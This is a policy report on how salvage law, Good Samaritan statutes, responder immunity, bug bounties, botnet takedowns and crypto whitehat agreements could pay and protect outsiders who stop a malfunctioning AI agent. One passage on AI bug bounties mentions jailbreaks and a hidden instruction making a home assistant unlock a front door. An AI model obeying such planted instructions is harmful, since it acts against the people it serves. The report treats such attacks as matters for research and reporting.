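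Salvors argued that they should be paid for what they achieve as well as for their time. They rescued ships carrying an average of about a million tonnes of potential pollutants a year, though they conceded that much of this would never have leaked. Their income from nearly 2,900 cases averaged only about 8 percent of the value of the property saved. Bishop adds that in almost a quarter of cases salvors received only the safety net. There was also an argument about who should pay. When a salvor's efforts against pollution increase an ordinary reward, the insurers of the ship and cargo pay the whole increase, although they don't insure the owner against pollution claims. The International Salvage Union (2010) had argued earlier that such awards would cost insurers less overall than an environmental catastrophe.

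Shipowners and their liability insurers opposed the plan. De la Rue and Anderson argued that even after a real spill, experts often need years to separate its effects from natural changes in fish and bird populations. They said estimating the effects of a spill that never happened would be close to speculation and would revive the long disputes that SCOPIC had ended. The salvors replied that arbitrators already judge what would have happened to a ship without help. They do, but unlike a ship, a seabird has no market price. *Environmental Salvage and the 1989 Salvage Convention* (2014), an article in the *Environmental Law Review*, likewise concludes that tribunals can't calculate the two kinds of award on the same principles.

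The opponents also said they knew of no modern case in which the financial risk had kept a salvor away. This is good evidence that the safety net works once an accident has happened. It is weaker evidence that companies will keep buying tugs. De la Rue and Anderson accepted that a decline in the industry's capacity would be a serious concern.

In October 2012 the Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers, decided at a conference in Beijing not to support the proposal. China's transport minister told the salvors he was disappointed, according to the International Salvage Union's *Salvage World Q4 2012* (2012).

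The salvage industry has struggled since. The number of Lloyd's contracts had already fallen from about 200 a year to fewer than 100 by 2012, and Faure and Yu report that it kept falling. Wreck removal came to earn salvors more than rescues under the Lloyd's contract, but income from wreck removal fell by 65 percent in 2020. Ardent, formed by merging three well-known salvage businesses, closed the same year. A more recent gCaptain article is headlined *Salvage Industry Showed Signs of Recovery in 2024*. It is hard to tell how much of the decline came from low pay and how much from fewer accidents.

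The United States relies less on rewards and instead requires shipowners to sign contracts with named salvors in advance, with agreed rates and response times. Hess adds that the US Navy can step in when private companies lack the equipment.

### Paying for harm an AI agent didn't do

Article 14 and SCOPIC apply only to ships, so lawmakers would need new rules to use either method for AI. The main advantage is that payment wouldn't depend on what the failing system is worth. Suppose a security company spends $40,000 over a weekend tracing the invoice agent through the records of forty firms and stopping it. The company would receive its expenses plus 30 percent, or $52,000, even though the operator's software is worth only $3,000. The operator would pay most of this, but the company's work would have reduced the operator's liability to the firms. If the operator would otherwise have owed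 them $200,000, it would still save money.

The same formula does little for the researcher who presses the stop button. Her work cost $500, so she would get $650, or $1,000 at most. She also faces an expected legal cost of $4,000, which the formula leaves out because it isn't an expense until somebody sues her. Payment based on expenses suits long, expensive work, but someone whose intervention costs little and is legally risky needs immunity more than a percentage added to her expenses.

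Basing payment on expenses also avoids most of the argument about what the agent would have done next. Suppose it had changed the records of twelve firms before the researcher stopped it, and all twelve noticed the wrong bank details before paying anyone. An arbitrator who reasoned as in the Scottish case might doubt that the other twenty-eight firms would have lost anything, and refuse her an increase. She would still recover her expenses, because she had reasonable grounds to fear a loss. Lawmakers could let a tribunal award expenses whenever the fear was reasonable, and add an increase only when the agent's logs showed clearly what it would have done next.

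Paying by the hour is riskier for AI than at sea because the customer is less able to supervise the work. Faure and Yu argue that payment by results is most useful when the customer can't watch the work, and that payment for services is fine when the customer can. A shipowner can send a representative to the wreck, but the invoice agent's operator is asleep, so nobody is checking whether the security company needed the whole weekend. A published list of rates for analysts and computing time would limit what the company could charge per hour, but not the number of hours. A tribunal would still have to examine the company's records or set a maximum for each kind of job.

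The other difficulty is collecting the money. SCOPIC works because shipowners' liability insurers can provide $3 million in two days. The invoice agent's operator may have no insurance, and the firms may be unable to prove that the operator is liable to them. For pollution, Faure and Yu propose making the polluter liable without proof of fault and requiring insurance. If nobody can find a solvent polluter, as with barrels of oil dumped anonymously at sea, they prefer a levy on the companies in that trade to general taxation, because the levy gives those companies a reason to watch one another. An agent that no one claims is much like those barrels, and a levy on the companies that sell or host such agents could pay whoever stops it.

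## When are emergency helpers protected from lawsuits?

A researcher who gets her $500 back for stopping the invoice agent still faces an expected legal cost of $4,000. People who stop to help at road accidents can have a similar fear of being sued. Under American common law, a passer-by has no duty to help a stranger, but anyone who does help must take reasonable care and may owe damages for a mistake. Driving on is therefore the safest choice legally. Good Samaritan statutes reduce the risk for people who stop. California passed the first one in 1959, to protect doctors, and every US state now has some version.

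Section 1799.102 of California's Health and Safety Code, whose current wording comes from the California Legislature's *AB 83* (2009), protects ordinary people too. Someone who helps at the scene of an emergency, in good faith and without compensation, is immune from civil damages unless their conduct was grossly negligent, willful or wanton. The statute doesn't apply in emergency rooms or other places that usually offer medical care. Many states also exclude people whose jobs require them to help.

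The researcher acts in good faith, owes the operator nothing and asks for no money, but the statute almost certainly wouldn't protect her. The surrounding part of the code defines an emergency as a situation in which someone needs immediate medical attention, and wrong bank details don't create one. An agent changing drug doses in a hospital might create one, but the statute doesn't apply in places that usually offer medical care. It would cover a bystander who unplugs a robot that has pinned someone to the pavement, but only against civil claims, not prosecution.

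The ban on payment also makes this kind of statute hard to combine with rewards. An ambulance company needs immunity less because it can buy insurance and include the cost in its prices, which a researcher who earns a $1,000 reward and risks a $20,000 claim cannot do. If a legislature created a reward and copied California's wording, offering her the money would take away her immunity. Even repaying her $500 might count as compensation.

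Helpers can be paid and still be protected, though. Section 1799.106 of the California Health and Safety Code makes firefighters, police officers and ambulance crews, including those on salary, liable for emergency medical work only if they were grossly negligent or acted in bad faith.

### The friend in the wrecked car

After a Halloween night out in 2004, a car carrying Alexandra Van Horn hit a light pole in Los Angeles County at about 45 miles per hour. Her friend Lisa Torti, who had been in another car, pulled her out. Torti said she had seen smoke and liquid and feared an explosion. Other witnesses saw no smoke, and Van Horn said Torti had yanked her out "like a rag doll". Van Horn was permanently paralyzed and sued Torti, alleging that she had caused the paralysis.

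Section 1799.102 then protected anyone who gave "emergency care", without specifying what kind. In *Van Horn v. Watson* (December 2008), four of the seven justices of the Supreme Court of California held that it meant medical care, which Torti didn't claim to have given. The statute was in a part of the code about emergency medical services, and a broader reading would have made several other immunity laws unnecessary. One of those laws protected people who help at boating accidents, including by arranging salvage or a tow. The majority was also reluctant to assume that legislators had meant to override the common-law duty of care without saying so clearly.

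Justice Marvin Baxter objected that this produced absurd results. A passer-by who carried someone out of a burning building could be sued for injuring them on the way out, but not for botching their resuscitation on the sidewalk.

Five days after the ruling, a legislator introduced a bill to reverse it, and the bill became law the following August. The new law covers "medical or nonmedical care", but it does not protect ordinary helpers who are grossly negligent. The old statute had protected any unpaid helper who acted in good faith, and unpaid medical, police and emergency personnel kept that stronger protection. An off-duty paramedic therefore has more protection than an untrained passer-by, although the paramedic is better able to judge whether moving someone is dangerous. The change did not help Torti because it applied only to lawsuits filed after it took effect.

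Courts could read an AI statute as narrowly as in *Van Horn*. If the statute protected people who "stop" an AI agent, a judge might exclude someone who changed a password, moved threatened records to a safe place or copied the agent's logs. Legislators could avoid this by listing the acts they want to protect.

### Laws that require people to help

Vermont protects emergency helpers and also requires people to help. Since 1968, anyone there who knows that someone is "exposed to grave physical harm" has had to give reasonable assistance, unless helping would be dangerous or interfere with important duties to others, or someone else is already helping. Vermont Statutes Online's *Emergency medical care* caps the fine for willfully refusing at $100. The Vermont General Assembly's *H.289* (2009) proposed raising the cap to $1,000, but it hasn't changed. If the fatal escalator accident had happened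 in Vermont, riders who understood the danger and walked on could have faced that fine.

Vermont protects people who help in an emergency from lawsuits unless they are grossly negligent or expect to be paid. Germany and France punish failure to help more severely than Vermont does, with maximum prison sentences of one year in Germany and five years in France.

A duty like Vermont's would suit the researcher poorly. It applies only to people who know about the danger, and she found the failing agent only because she was curious enough to look. If finding one obliged her to deal with it, she might stop looking. The duty would suit a hosting company better, because the company receives complaints whether it wants them or not. But a company with a duty to act would no longer be a volunteer, so it would earn no reward under salvage-style rules.

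US federal law requires ship captains to assist at marine accidents. According to the official notes on govinfo, the law protects helpers who act in an "ordinary, reasonable, or prudent manner". A 2010 column on MarineLink, a shipping news site, calls such immunity "illusory" because maritime law wouldn't hold a careful helper liable anyway. Immunity therefore adds protection only if it covers at least some careless mistakes.

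### Paid responders and the Deepwater Horizon

Good Samaritan statutes don't protect many of the people who do most of the work in a large emergency, because those people are paid. Congress addressed this for oil spills after the *Exxon Valdez* disaster. Under section 1321(c)(4) of title 33 of the U.S. Code, a person who helps with a spill, whether paid or not, doesn't owe damages or removal costs resulting from that help if it was consistent with the government's National Contingency Plan or directed by the President.

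It also makes the party responsible for the spill liable for whatever the helper would have owed. If a similar rule covered the invoice agent and the researcher ruined the payroll run by pressing the button, the operator's customers could still claim their $20,000, but from the operator instead of the researcher. The operator has more control over that loss than she does, because it could build a stop button that waits for payments to finish.

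The protection doesn't cover gross negligence or any claim for personal injury or death. The exception for injury and death became important in 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and oil flowed from its well for three months. That December, lawyers for clean-up workers and coastal residents filed a joint complaint against BP and others, including the companies that BP and the government had brought in to deal with the oil. The lawyers said that oil and chemical dispersants had made people ill and that workers had lacked proper protective equipment.

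Because these were injury claims, the clean-up companies needed other defenses. They argued that contractors who carry out government orders share the government's immunity, and that state law can't punish them for obeying federal instructions. Judge Carl Barbier describes what followed in *In Re* (2016), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana. In 2011 he refused to dismiss the claims because the defenses depended on whether the companies had followed orders. In 2014 he told the remaining plaintiffs to produce specific evidence that a company had exceeded its instructions. He received 102 questionnaires, but only eleven answered every question. He dismissed most of the claims in February 2016 and nine of the remaining eleven that August.

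The last two claims were against DRC Emergency Services. One came from the parents of a worker who had died of leukemia. They said the worker had been given no protective equipment. Federal rules required employers to provide it, so DRC might not have been following orders. Barbier let the claims continue.

Marine News (2016) welcomed the February ruling but noted the years of litigation and legal fees that preceded it. According to an undated analysis on MarineLink, no reported case has held a responder, other than the party responsible for the spill, liable for damage caused by the response. Most of the cost therefore seems to come from defending lawsuits rather than losing them.

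According to Hess's 2013 thesis, the response industry lobbied for immunity to cover injury and death. It also wanted plaintiffs to have to demonstrate gross negligence, not just allege it, and to pay the responder's legal costs if they failed.

Immunity helps the researcher more if judges dismiss weak cases early. Without immunity, she faced a 2 percent chance of a lawsuit costing $200,000, for an expected cost of $4,000. Suppose immunity halves the chance of a suit. Her expected cost falls to $2,000 if a plaintiff can still keep the case going for years by alleging gross negligence, and to $500 if a judge dismisses weak cases early, at a cost of $50,000 each.

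Contracts can also return liability to the helper. BP had hired two of the clean-up companies for nearly $2 billion, and they had promised in their contracts to cover some of its losses. BP later asked them to cover about 2,000 injury claims by their own workers (Jones, 2022, *O'Brien's Response Management, L.L.C. v. BP Exploration & Production, Incorporated*). The appeals court ruled that one company didn't have to pay for most of its share because BP had broken their agreement, and sent the rest back for a claim-by-claim review. A hosting company's contract with an agent's operator could contain similar promises, so a law that moves liability to the operator would need to specify whether a contract can move it back.

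### Permission before a cleanup

Volunteers who want to clean up abandoned mines have time to ask for permission first. The United States has more than 100,000 abandoned hardrock mine sites, which would cost at least $50 billion to clean up, according to figures in the Environmental Protection Agency's *Empowering Good Samaritans to Make a Difference* (2026). A charity that tried to treat the water flowing from an abandoned mine could become liable for the pollution that remained. Congress began considering bills to fix this in 1999.

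In December 2024 the U.S. Congress passed the *Good Samaritan Remediation of Abandoned Hardrock Mines Act of 2024*. It lets EPA issue up to 15 permits over seven years to people who didn't own the mine, cause the pollution or have legal responsibility for it. Applicants must show that the project is low-risk and that they can pay to finish it and deal with foreseeable problems. If EPA finds an owner or operator who is liable and can pay, it must refuse the permit. EPA has 180 days to decide on a complete application, though it can extend the deadline. If it doesn't act in time, the application fails.

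A permit holder is then protected from most claims and penalties under the two main federal pollution laws, including those over pollution that was already there. The protection can end if the permit holder breaks the terms and leaves conditions measurably worse than the baseline recorded in the permit. The act also excludes work that opens, plugs or alters a mine entrance. In 2015 an EPA crew digging at the entrance of the Gold King Mine in Colorado accidentally released about three million gallons of polluted water.

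The process is slow. Mitchell Williams' *Good Samaritan Remediation of Abandoned Hardrock Mines* covers a July 16, 2026, notice of the first permit application, from the conservation group Trout Unlimited. EPA signed the permit that September, 21 months after the act became law. EPA's *Good Samaritan Remediation of Abandoned Hardrock Mines Program* reports that the group had finished its fieldwork by October. The project was to remove up to 790 tons of contaminated mine waste beside a creek in Washington State.

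The researcher can't wait 180 days, but a government could approve people in advance, without knowing which agent they would stop, and copy the exclusion for dangerous work. A permit might cover cancelling passwords and pausing servers but not deleting data. The comparison with a baseline would also be useful because it doesn't require her to know how the operator's system works, though she would need a record of the system's condition before she touched it.

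### Damaging a drone that gets in the way

California's drone immunity is probably the closest existing law to an immunity for people who stop AI agents, because it protects people who damage a machine that is causing trouble. In 2015, hobbyists' drones delayed aircraft fighting wildfires. Unmanned Aerial Online's *First-Responder Drone Bill Makes Its Way Through Calif. Legislature Again* (2016) reports that Governor Jerry Brown vetoed an earlier bill, also in 2015. The sponsor removed the criminal penalties and tried again, and the California Legislature's *SB 807* (2016) became law.

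Under section 43.101 of the California Civil Code, an emergency responder is not liable for damaging a drone that was interfering with emergency services such as firefighting. The section covers volunteers, paid or unpaid, and private companies. The protection doesn't depend on whether the drone's owner was at fault or the responder was careful, which avoids much of the uncertainty in the necessity defense.

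But the responder must be acting under express or implied authority from a local public body. Neither the researcher nor a homeowner annoyed by a drone over the garden has that authority. The immunity also covers only damage to the drone, so if the drone falls on someone, that person can still sue. The immunity is civil, so it doesn't affect the federal law that makes destroying an aircraft a crime.

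A similar law for AI agents would stop the operator from suing over the agent or the server it runs on. This would help the researcher little, because the largest risk is the $20,000 payroll run, which belongs to the operator's customers.

### Do these laws change what people do?

There is little evidence that ordinary Good Samaritan statutes make people more likely to help. In a 1963 survey by the American Medical Association, about half of doctors said they would stop at an emergency, whether or not their state had such a law. However, the doctors may not have acted as they said they would, and the statutes were new at the time.

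*Rescue Without Law* (Hyman, 2006) found that verified rescues in the United States outnumbered verified refusals by about 740 to 1, although most states impose no general duty to help. News reports probably exaggerate the ratio, because rescues are more newsworthy than refusals. Even so, a law can't increase helping much if nearly everyone already helps. There may be more room to increase helping online, where fewer people notice danger and ignoring it is easier.

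Many people who see a friend overdose hesitate to call an ambulance because they fear that the police will arrest them for possessing drugs. Most US states now have overdose Good Samaritan laws, which protect the caller, and usually the person who overdosed, from some drug charges. *With a Little Help from My Friends* (Rees et al., 2017) compared opioid deaths across states from 1999 to 2014, before and after the introduction of these laws and laws that made naloxone, an overdose antidote, easier to get. The naloxone laws were followed by 9 to 11 percent fewer deaths. The estimate for Good Samaritan laws was about as large but could be due to chance.

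McClellan and colleagues (2018), in *Opioid-Overdose Laws Association with Opioid Use and Overdose Mortality*, used similar data and estimated that the Good Samaritan laws reduced deaths by 15 percent, a result of borderline statistical significance. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed 17 studies in *Drug Misuse* (2021) and found that death rates were generally lower in states with these laws. It also found that awareness of the laws varied widely among the public and the police. Many states adopted several overdose measures at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

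These studies are relevant to AI because overdose laws address fear of prosecution, one of the researcher's main worries. But the laws mostly protect people who call for help, so the studies are better evidence for protecting her when she tells the hosting company about the open control page than when she presses the button herself. The protection would also ease her fear only if she knew about it at 2 a.m.

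The evidence on whether the risk of lawsuits deters professional responders is mainly anecdotal. After the Deepwater Horizon lawsuits, a lawyer for the American Salvage Association doubted that responders would act as boldly again without better protection. But the association's president told Hess in 2013 that "salvors will respond", and Hess found that they were still doing so. Those companies were paid for the work, though, and someone who expects to earn nothing might give up much sooner.

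### What should a helper have to know?

In the Lac-Mégantic disaster, an oil train rolled away after firefighters shut down its locomotive. The disaster is a warning against encouraging people to stop machines they don't understand. In *Runaway and Main-Track Derailment*, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2014) found that before the firefighters left, they discussed the train with the company's traffic controller and with a railway employee at the scene, a track foreman with no background in operating locomotives.

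The firefighters would probably have met any of the standards in these laws. They followed the owner's instructions and spoke to its staff, so a court could hardly call them careless, let alone grossly negligent. Prosecutors instead charged three railway employees, and a jury acquitted all three in 2018. Because the firefighters took such care, the disaster is weak evidence that immunity lets reckless people escape. It better supports the concern that even a careful shutdown can cause far more harm than the original problem, a risk that would be higher with a stranger who had read no instructions. For this reason, Perez treats systems that have to shut down in a particular order as a separate category.

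Immunity should depend on what a sudden stop could harm. If it could injure people, as at a chemical plant, the law could protect only helpers who followed posted instructions or got approval from someone who understood the equipment. If it threatens only data and money, the law could also protect people who acted with less information.

For those cases, gross negligence seems the best limit, as long as courts judge how the researcher made her decision and not how it turned out. She can't know what else the invoice agent's server is doing, but a court could reasonably expect her to read the control page, try to reach the operator and choose the least drastic option available.

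It could also ask whether she should have waited to learn more. Suppose the agent's $200,000 of damage builds up evenly over the 55 hours from 2 a.m. on Saturday to 9 a.m. on Monday, so each hour of delay costs about $3,600. Pressing the button immediately has an expected cost of $2,000 because it might interrupt payroll. If she could find out how to avoid that in half an hour, she should check first, because the delay would cost only about $1,800. If checking would take an hour, she should press the button. If the page shows that payroll will finish in ten minutes, pressing the button immediately would be hard to excuse.

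A good-faith standard would be easier for her to meet, since she would only need to mean well. But it would also protect someone who ignored the payroll warning on the screen, and customers would have reason to object. Under an ordinary negligence standard, she could be liable even if the screen had shown no warning. Months later, a jury that knew about the payroll run might decide that a reasonable person would have waited.

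### Who should pay for the damage?

If the researcher is immune, someone else has to bear the $20,000 loss from the payroll run that the stop ruined. Who that is would depend on which of the laws above legislators adapted to AI.

| Law adapted to AI | What it would require before she acted | Who would bear the $20,000 if she was careful |
|---|---|---|
| California's Good Samaritan statute | Nothing | The customers, unless the operator was at fault |
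| Oil-spill responder immunity | An official plan or order covering the stop | The operator |
| Mine cleanup act | A permit | The customers, unless the operator was at fault |
| Drone immunity | Authority from a public body | Possibly the researcher, because it covers only the operator's own machine |

Charging the operator seems fairest. Its agent created the emergency, and the operator chose how the stop button works and would have owed much more if the agent had run until Monday. The operator's customers could also recover their money without proving that the researcher was careless. The oil-spill law excludes injury and death from this arrangement, but an AI law should probably cover them. Otherwise, a stranger who stops a hospital's agent from changing drug doses would have the least protection when lives are at stake.

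An outsider who stops a failing AI system should remain liable for gross negligence, since the operator would have a fair complaint if she caused unnecessary damage. A tribunal could reduce her reward for lesser mistakes, as it can for a marine salvor who breaches the duty of care. That would give her a reason to be careful without putting her savings at risk over such mistakes.

This arrangement fails if the operator can't pay. The railway at Lac-Mégantic had only C$25 million of liability insurance, and it sought bankruptcy protection within weeks. Other companies connected with the train and its cargo eventually paid most of a settlement fund of about C$450 million for victims and other creditors. In 2015, Canada required railways to carry between C$25 million and C$1 billion of insurance, depending on what and how much they transport. It also made railways that carry crude oil liable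 up to their required insurance amount without proof of fault, and set up a fund for losses above that amount, financed by a levy on oil shippers.

If a fund raised by a levy on AI companies paid people for stopping agents whose operators were missing or insolvent, it could also compensate the payroll customers instead of leaving them to sue the researcher. This compensation would cost the fund an average of $2,000 for each stop like hers, which prevents $200,000 of damage.

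## How has computer security paid and protected outsiders?

The operator of the invoice agent could have arranged in advance to pay the researcher by running a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay strangers who report security flaws. Netscape, which made an early web browser, started one of the first in 1995, and most large technology companies now have one. A control page open to the internet with no password is the kind of flaw these companies pay people to report.

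A bounty program publishes which systems strangers may test and what they may do to them. People who follow those rules have the owner's permission for access that might otherwise be a crime. Many programs add a safe harbor, a promise not to sue over good-faith research. But the permission covers only finding and reporting flaws. Programs usually tell researchers to stop once they have shown that a flaw exists, and forbid them to change other people's data or interrupt a service. The researcher could therefore earn a bounty by emailing the operator about the missing password, but could lose it by pressing the button, even if nobody would read the email until Monday, too late to help the forty firms.

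The US Justice Department's policy of not charging good-faith researchers goes slightly further. It covers "correction" of a security flaw, if the researcher takes care to avoid harm. Putting a password on the control page might qualify. It is harder to argue that stopping the agent would, because the agent's mistakes with bank details aren't a security flaw. The policy also doesn't prevent state charges or private lawsuits.

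AI companies have extended bounties to the behavior of their models. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method of getting past a model's safeguards on many dangerous questions. Google opened a separate AI bounty program that October, with rewards of up to $30,000. Its best-paid category was "rogue actions", such as a hidden instruction that makes a home assistant unlock someone's front door. Google pays people who demonstrate such an attack, but it would pay nothing to someone who saw one happening at a neighbor's house and stopped it.

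HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other companies, published a safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorized, but it does not protect people who stop a system.

### Britain's narrow defense

In December 2025 Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a statutory defense to the Computer Misuse Act for researchers who "spot and share vulnerabilities", according to CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister* (2025). By May 2026 the government had put the reform in its National Security Bill, Computer Weekly reported.

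The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes a very limited defense, based on accounts from people briefed on the plan. It would cover only scanning internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify, about 300 people in an industry that employs nearly 70,000. They would have to carry out the tests personally, and the government had not addressed whether they could use an AI agent. Even if the researcher qualified, she could look for the control page but would have to stop once she saw that it had no password.

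Campaigners proposed a broader defense in evidence to the UK Parliament. A court would consider whether the benefits of an act outweighed its harms, whether it was proportionate, what the person intended and whether they were competent. The researcher could argue that she had prevented far more damage than she risked, and that pausing an agent is less drastic than deleting it. Competence would be the hardest for her to show because she had never seen the system before. The government fears that criminals could use a broad defense to escape liability, and Jarvis (2026) told Parliament that any change needed strong safeguards against misuse.

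### Volunteers against Conficker

Outsiders have also interrupted live systems, most often botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have secretly infected and control remotely. Conficker, a worm that appeared in late 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Each day, the infected machines generated a list of 250 web addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's makers could generate the same list, so they needed to register only a few of the addresses to control the machines. Security researchers worked out how the list was generated and began registering the addresses first.

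*Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), written for ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet addresses, describes how the effort against Conficker was funded. By January 2009, a firm called Support Intelligence was registering 500 addresses a day at its own expense and asking for reimbursement. Microsoft and others contributed, but Neustar, which ran the .biz addresses, still considered the arrangement "fundamentally unsustainable."

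A few months earlier, the security firm FireEye had used the same method to keep another botnet, Srizbi, away from its operators. After about two weeks, FireEye could no longer afford to continue and the operators regained control, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. Promptly reimbursing FireEye might have prevented that. For Conficker, ICANN waived its fees and most of the companies that register addresses charged nothing. Microsoft's $250,000 reward was for information leading to the arrest of the worm's makers, not for containing the worm.

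In February 2009 the volunteers formed the Conficker Working Group, which had no power to compel anyone to help. The worm's makers responded with a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from April 1, spread across more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the registries, which control each country's addresses, to block the ones on the worm's list. Most agreed. A few replied that blocking would break their country's law, and some wanted a court order first. Piscitello notes that when the list changes every day, even a one-day wait for an order can hinder the response.

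Nearly everyone The Rendon Group interviewed thought the volunteers had kept the worm's makers from gaining control of the botnet. But the volunteers had not removed the worm, and about seven million computers were still infected that October. They also wrongly shut down a few legitimate websites, which they restored when the owners complained. The study concedes that some people might question the volunteers' authority to take down websites without oversight.

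ICANN later created a faster way to waive registries' contractual duties in an emergency. A registry facing a serious threat can request a waiver for steps it might take or has already taken. A hosting company that fears a claim from the invoice agent's operator could benefit from a similar waiver. But ICANN can waive these duties because the registries owe them to ICANN. The hosting company would need either a waiver from the operator, who is asleep and can't grant one, or protection from a legislature.

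### What a judge's approval adds

Microsoft sued the unknown operators of Waledac, a botnet that could send more than 1.5 billion spam emails a day, rather than rely on goodwill to stop it. After Microsoft had spent months investigating, a federal judge in Virginia ordered 277 web addresses cut off on February 22, 2010 (Cranton, 2010, *Cracking Down on Botnets*). Microsoft had more reason to act than most outsiders, because Waledac had directed about 651 million spam emails at its Hotmail service in 18 days.

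Martin (2010) reported in *Microsoft tackles Waledac* that the order forced VeriSign, which ran the .com addresses, to act. The order also gave VeriSign legal protection. A law blog, Hack-igations (2011), raised the question of whether VeriSign's steps would have counted as hacking without the order.

The judge acted before the operators knew about the case. Courts normally hear both sides first, but botnet operators who receive notice can move the network and destroy evidence, according to a presentation in ICANN's *DNS Abuse*. The operators never appeared in court, though they evidently learned of the lawsuit. According to Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010), they tried to take Microsoft's law firm offline and threatened one of the researchers. The court permanently transferred the addresses to Microsoft that October.

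American federal rules also protect the defendant. A private applicant for such an order must normally post security to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. In the invoice case, this would protect the operator but not the customers whose payroll run failed.

In 2011 the US government sent commands to computers infected with Coreflood, a program that had been recording people's keystrokes and stealing their bank details for nearly a decade. Krebs on Security (2011) reported that the government filed a civil complaint on April 11 and obtained a court order the next day. It seized five servers that controlled the infected computers and substituted its own. When an infected computer in the United States requested instructions, the new server sent Coreflood a command to stop running.

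The permission was narrow. Owners could opt out, and officials said they would not access any information stored on the computers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. The command worked only until the computer restarted, and then the server had to send it again. Officials needed the owner's written consent to remove Coreflood permanently. An order against an AI agent could similarly let an outsider pause it but not delete it.

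The *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) reports that by April 22, signals from infected computers had fallen by nearly 90 percent in the United States. But they had also fallen by more than 75 percent abroad, where the government sent no stop command, so the command can't explain most of the decline. Coreflood could no longer update itself anywhere, which gave antivirus companies time to catch up. The command most clearly helped by giving victims time. A hospital network with about 2,000 infected computers could repair them without also rushing to stop the theft of its data.

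The stop command worked partly because the Coreflood botnet was old, as Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) explains. Many newer botnets ignore commands that don't carry proof of coming from their operators, so a judge's permission to send a stop command doesn't ensure that it will work.

### How long an order takes

A prepared applicant can get an order in about a day. Prosecutors reused the Coreflood method against later botnets, including Gameover Zeus and Dridex (US Department of Justice, 2017). When prosecutors applied for an order against the Kelihos botnet on April 4, 2017, the court filed it the next day (*United States v. Levashov*, 2017). Preparation takes much longer, and Microsoft spent months on it for Waledac.

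In the invoice case, the forty firms stand to lose $200,000 by Monday, about $87,000 of it if they wait a day for an order. The order would still be worth having, but nobody is well placed to ask for it. The researcher has suffered no harm to sue over, and each firm stands to lose $5,000, probably less than it would pay lawyers to work through the weekend.

The firms might not have a suitable legal claim either. In 2025 Google sued over BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices. According to the *Preliminary Injunction Order*, Google relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a law against organized crime. Neither law covers an operator who didn't know what its agent was doing. A public agency could apply to a court on the firms' behalf, as the Justice Department did for Coreflood's victims, but a legislature would first have to give the agency a claim that covers accidents.

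Governments can also act without a judge. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. According to Perez, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and full access did not return until July 1. Officials disclosed no specific national-security finding. Before anyone lost access, a judge could have asked to see the officials' evidence and asked whether the order would affect people it wasn't aimed at.

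### Rescuing money during a theft

In August 2022 attackers exploited a flaw in Nomad, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains, the shared public ledgers that record who owns it. People using more than 300 addresses took over $186 million. Some were whitehats, well-meaning hackers who took money to keep it from the thieves, and Nomad recovered $38.8 million from them, according to Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor* (2024). Other whitehats were willing to help but didn't because they had no legal protection.

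Only what the rescuer does with the money afterwards distinguishes a rescue like this from a theft. She often can't switch off the program that holds the money, so she copies the thief's method and takes what is left.

The nonprofit Security Alliance wrote a standard agreement that lets a cryptocurrency project, known as a protocol, give outsiders permission in advance to rescue money from attackers. Security Alliance's *SEAL Whitehat Safe Harbor* describes the agreement as a public offer to anyone who follows the published terms, so rescuers don't have to sign anything or ask permission during an attack. The protocol lists the programs they may enter and the address they must return the money to. The lawyers Pettigrove and Bacina explain that the agreement also becomes part of the protocol's terms of service, so its users consent to rescues and give up claims against the rescuer.

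The agreement applies only during an "active exploit", a theft that is under way or about to happen. Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor for Whitehats* suggests as a rule of thumb that an attack is probably not active if a person has time to study and understand it. Anyone with that much time should call the organization's emergency line, SEAL 911. After a rescue, the whitehat must contact the protocol within six hours and return the money within 72. The agreement doesn't protect anyone who took part in the original attack.

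The standard reward is 10 percent of the money recovered, up to $1 million, according to Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor*, but protocols can set their own terms. Lido and Euler have chosen higher caps.

| Terms | Reward | Cap | Payment for rescuing $5 million | Payment for rescuing $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Alliance standard | 10 percent | $1 million | $500,000 | $1 million |
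| Lido | 10 percent | $2 million | $500,000 | $2 million |
| Euler | 10 percent | $2.5 million | $500,000 | $2.5 million |

Lido's cap also applies to the combined reward for all rescuers in an incident. If one recovered $20 million and another $10 million, they would split $2 million in proportion to those amounts, receiving about $1.33 million and $670,000.

The protocol's promise not to sue doesn't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. Security Alliance warns whitehats that they could face charges for anything they do outside the agreement's scope, and that a court might not enforce the whole agreement. The protocol's consent should still help, because computer-crime laws depend heavily on whether access was authorized. A separate legal defense fund pays some researchers' legal fees. For the researcher in the invoice case, who fears a $200,000 lawsuit, that help could be worth more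 than a $1,000 reward.

A whitehat who mistakes an ordinary transaction for a theft could lose money that was never in danger, and a guide hosted by The Red Guild lists accidental loss of funds among the risks. Security Alliance is therefore too optimistic when it tells protocols that they risk little by letting whitehats intervene because the worst outcome, a thief taking everything, is one they already face.

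By 2026, 29 protocols holding more than $20 billion had adopted the agreement, including Uniswap, a large cryptocurrency exchange. Security Alliance also reports that its emergency team and other whitehats have helped recover more than $150 million from live attacks, but that figure isn't limited to rescues under the agreement.

In November 2025, thieves took more than $100 million from Balancer, another exchange that had adopted the agreement. According to a proposal to Balancer's members later that month, outside whitehats had rescued about $3.9 million and would receive a 10 percent reward. Some gave up their reward to stay anonymous. Like a hired tug under salvage law, a security firm that helped rescue another $4.1 million was not eligible because it already worked for Balancer under contract.

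### When there is no money to return

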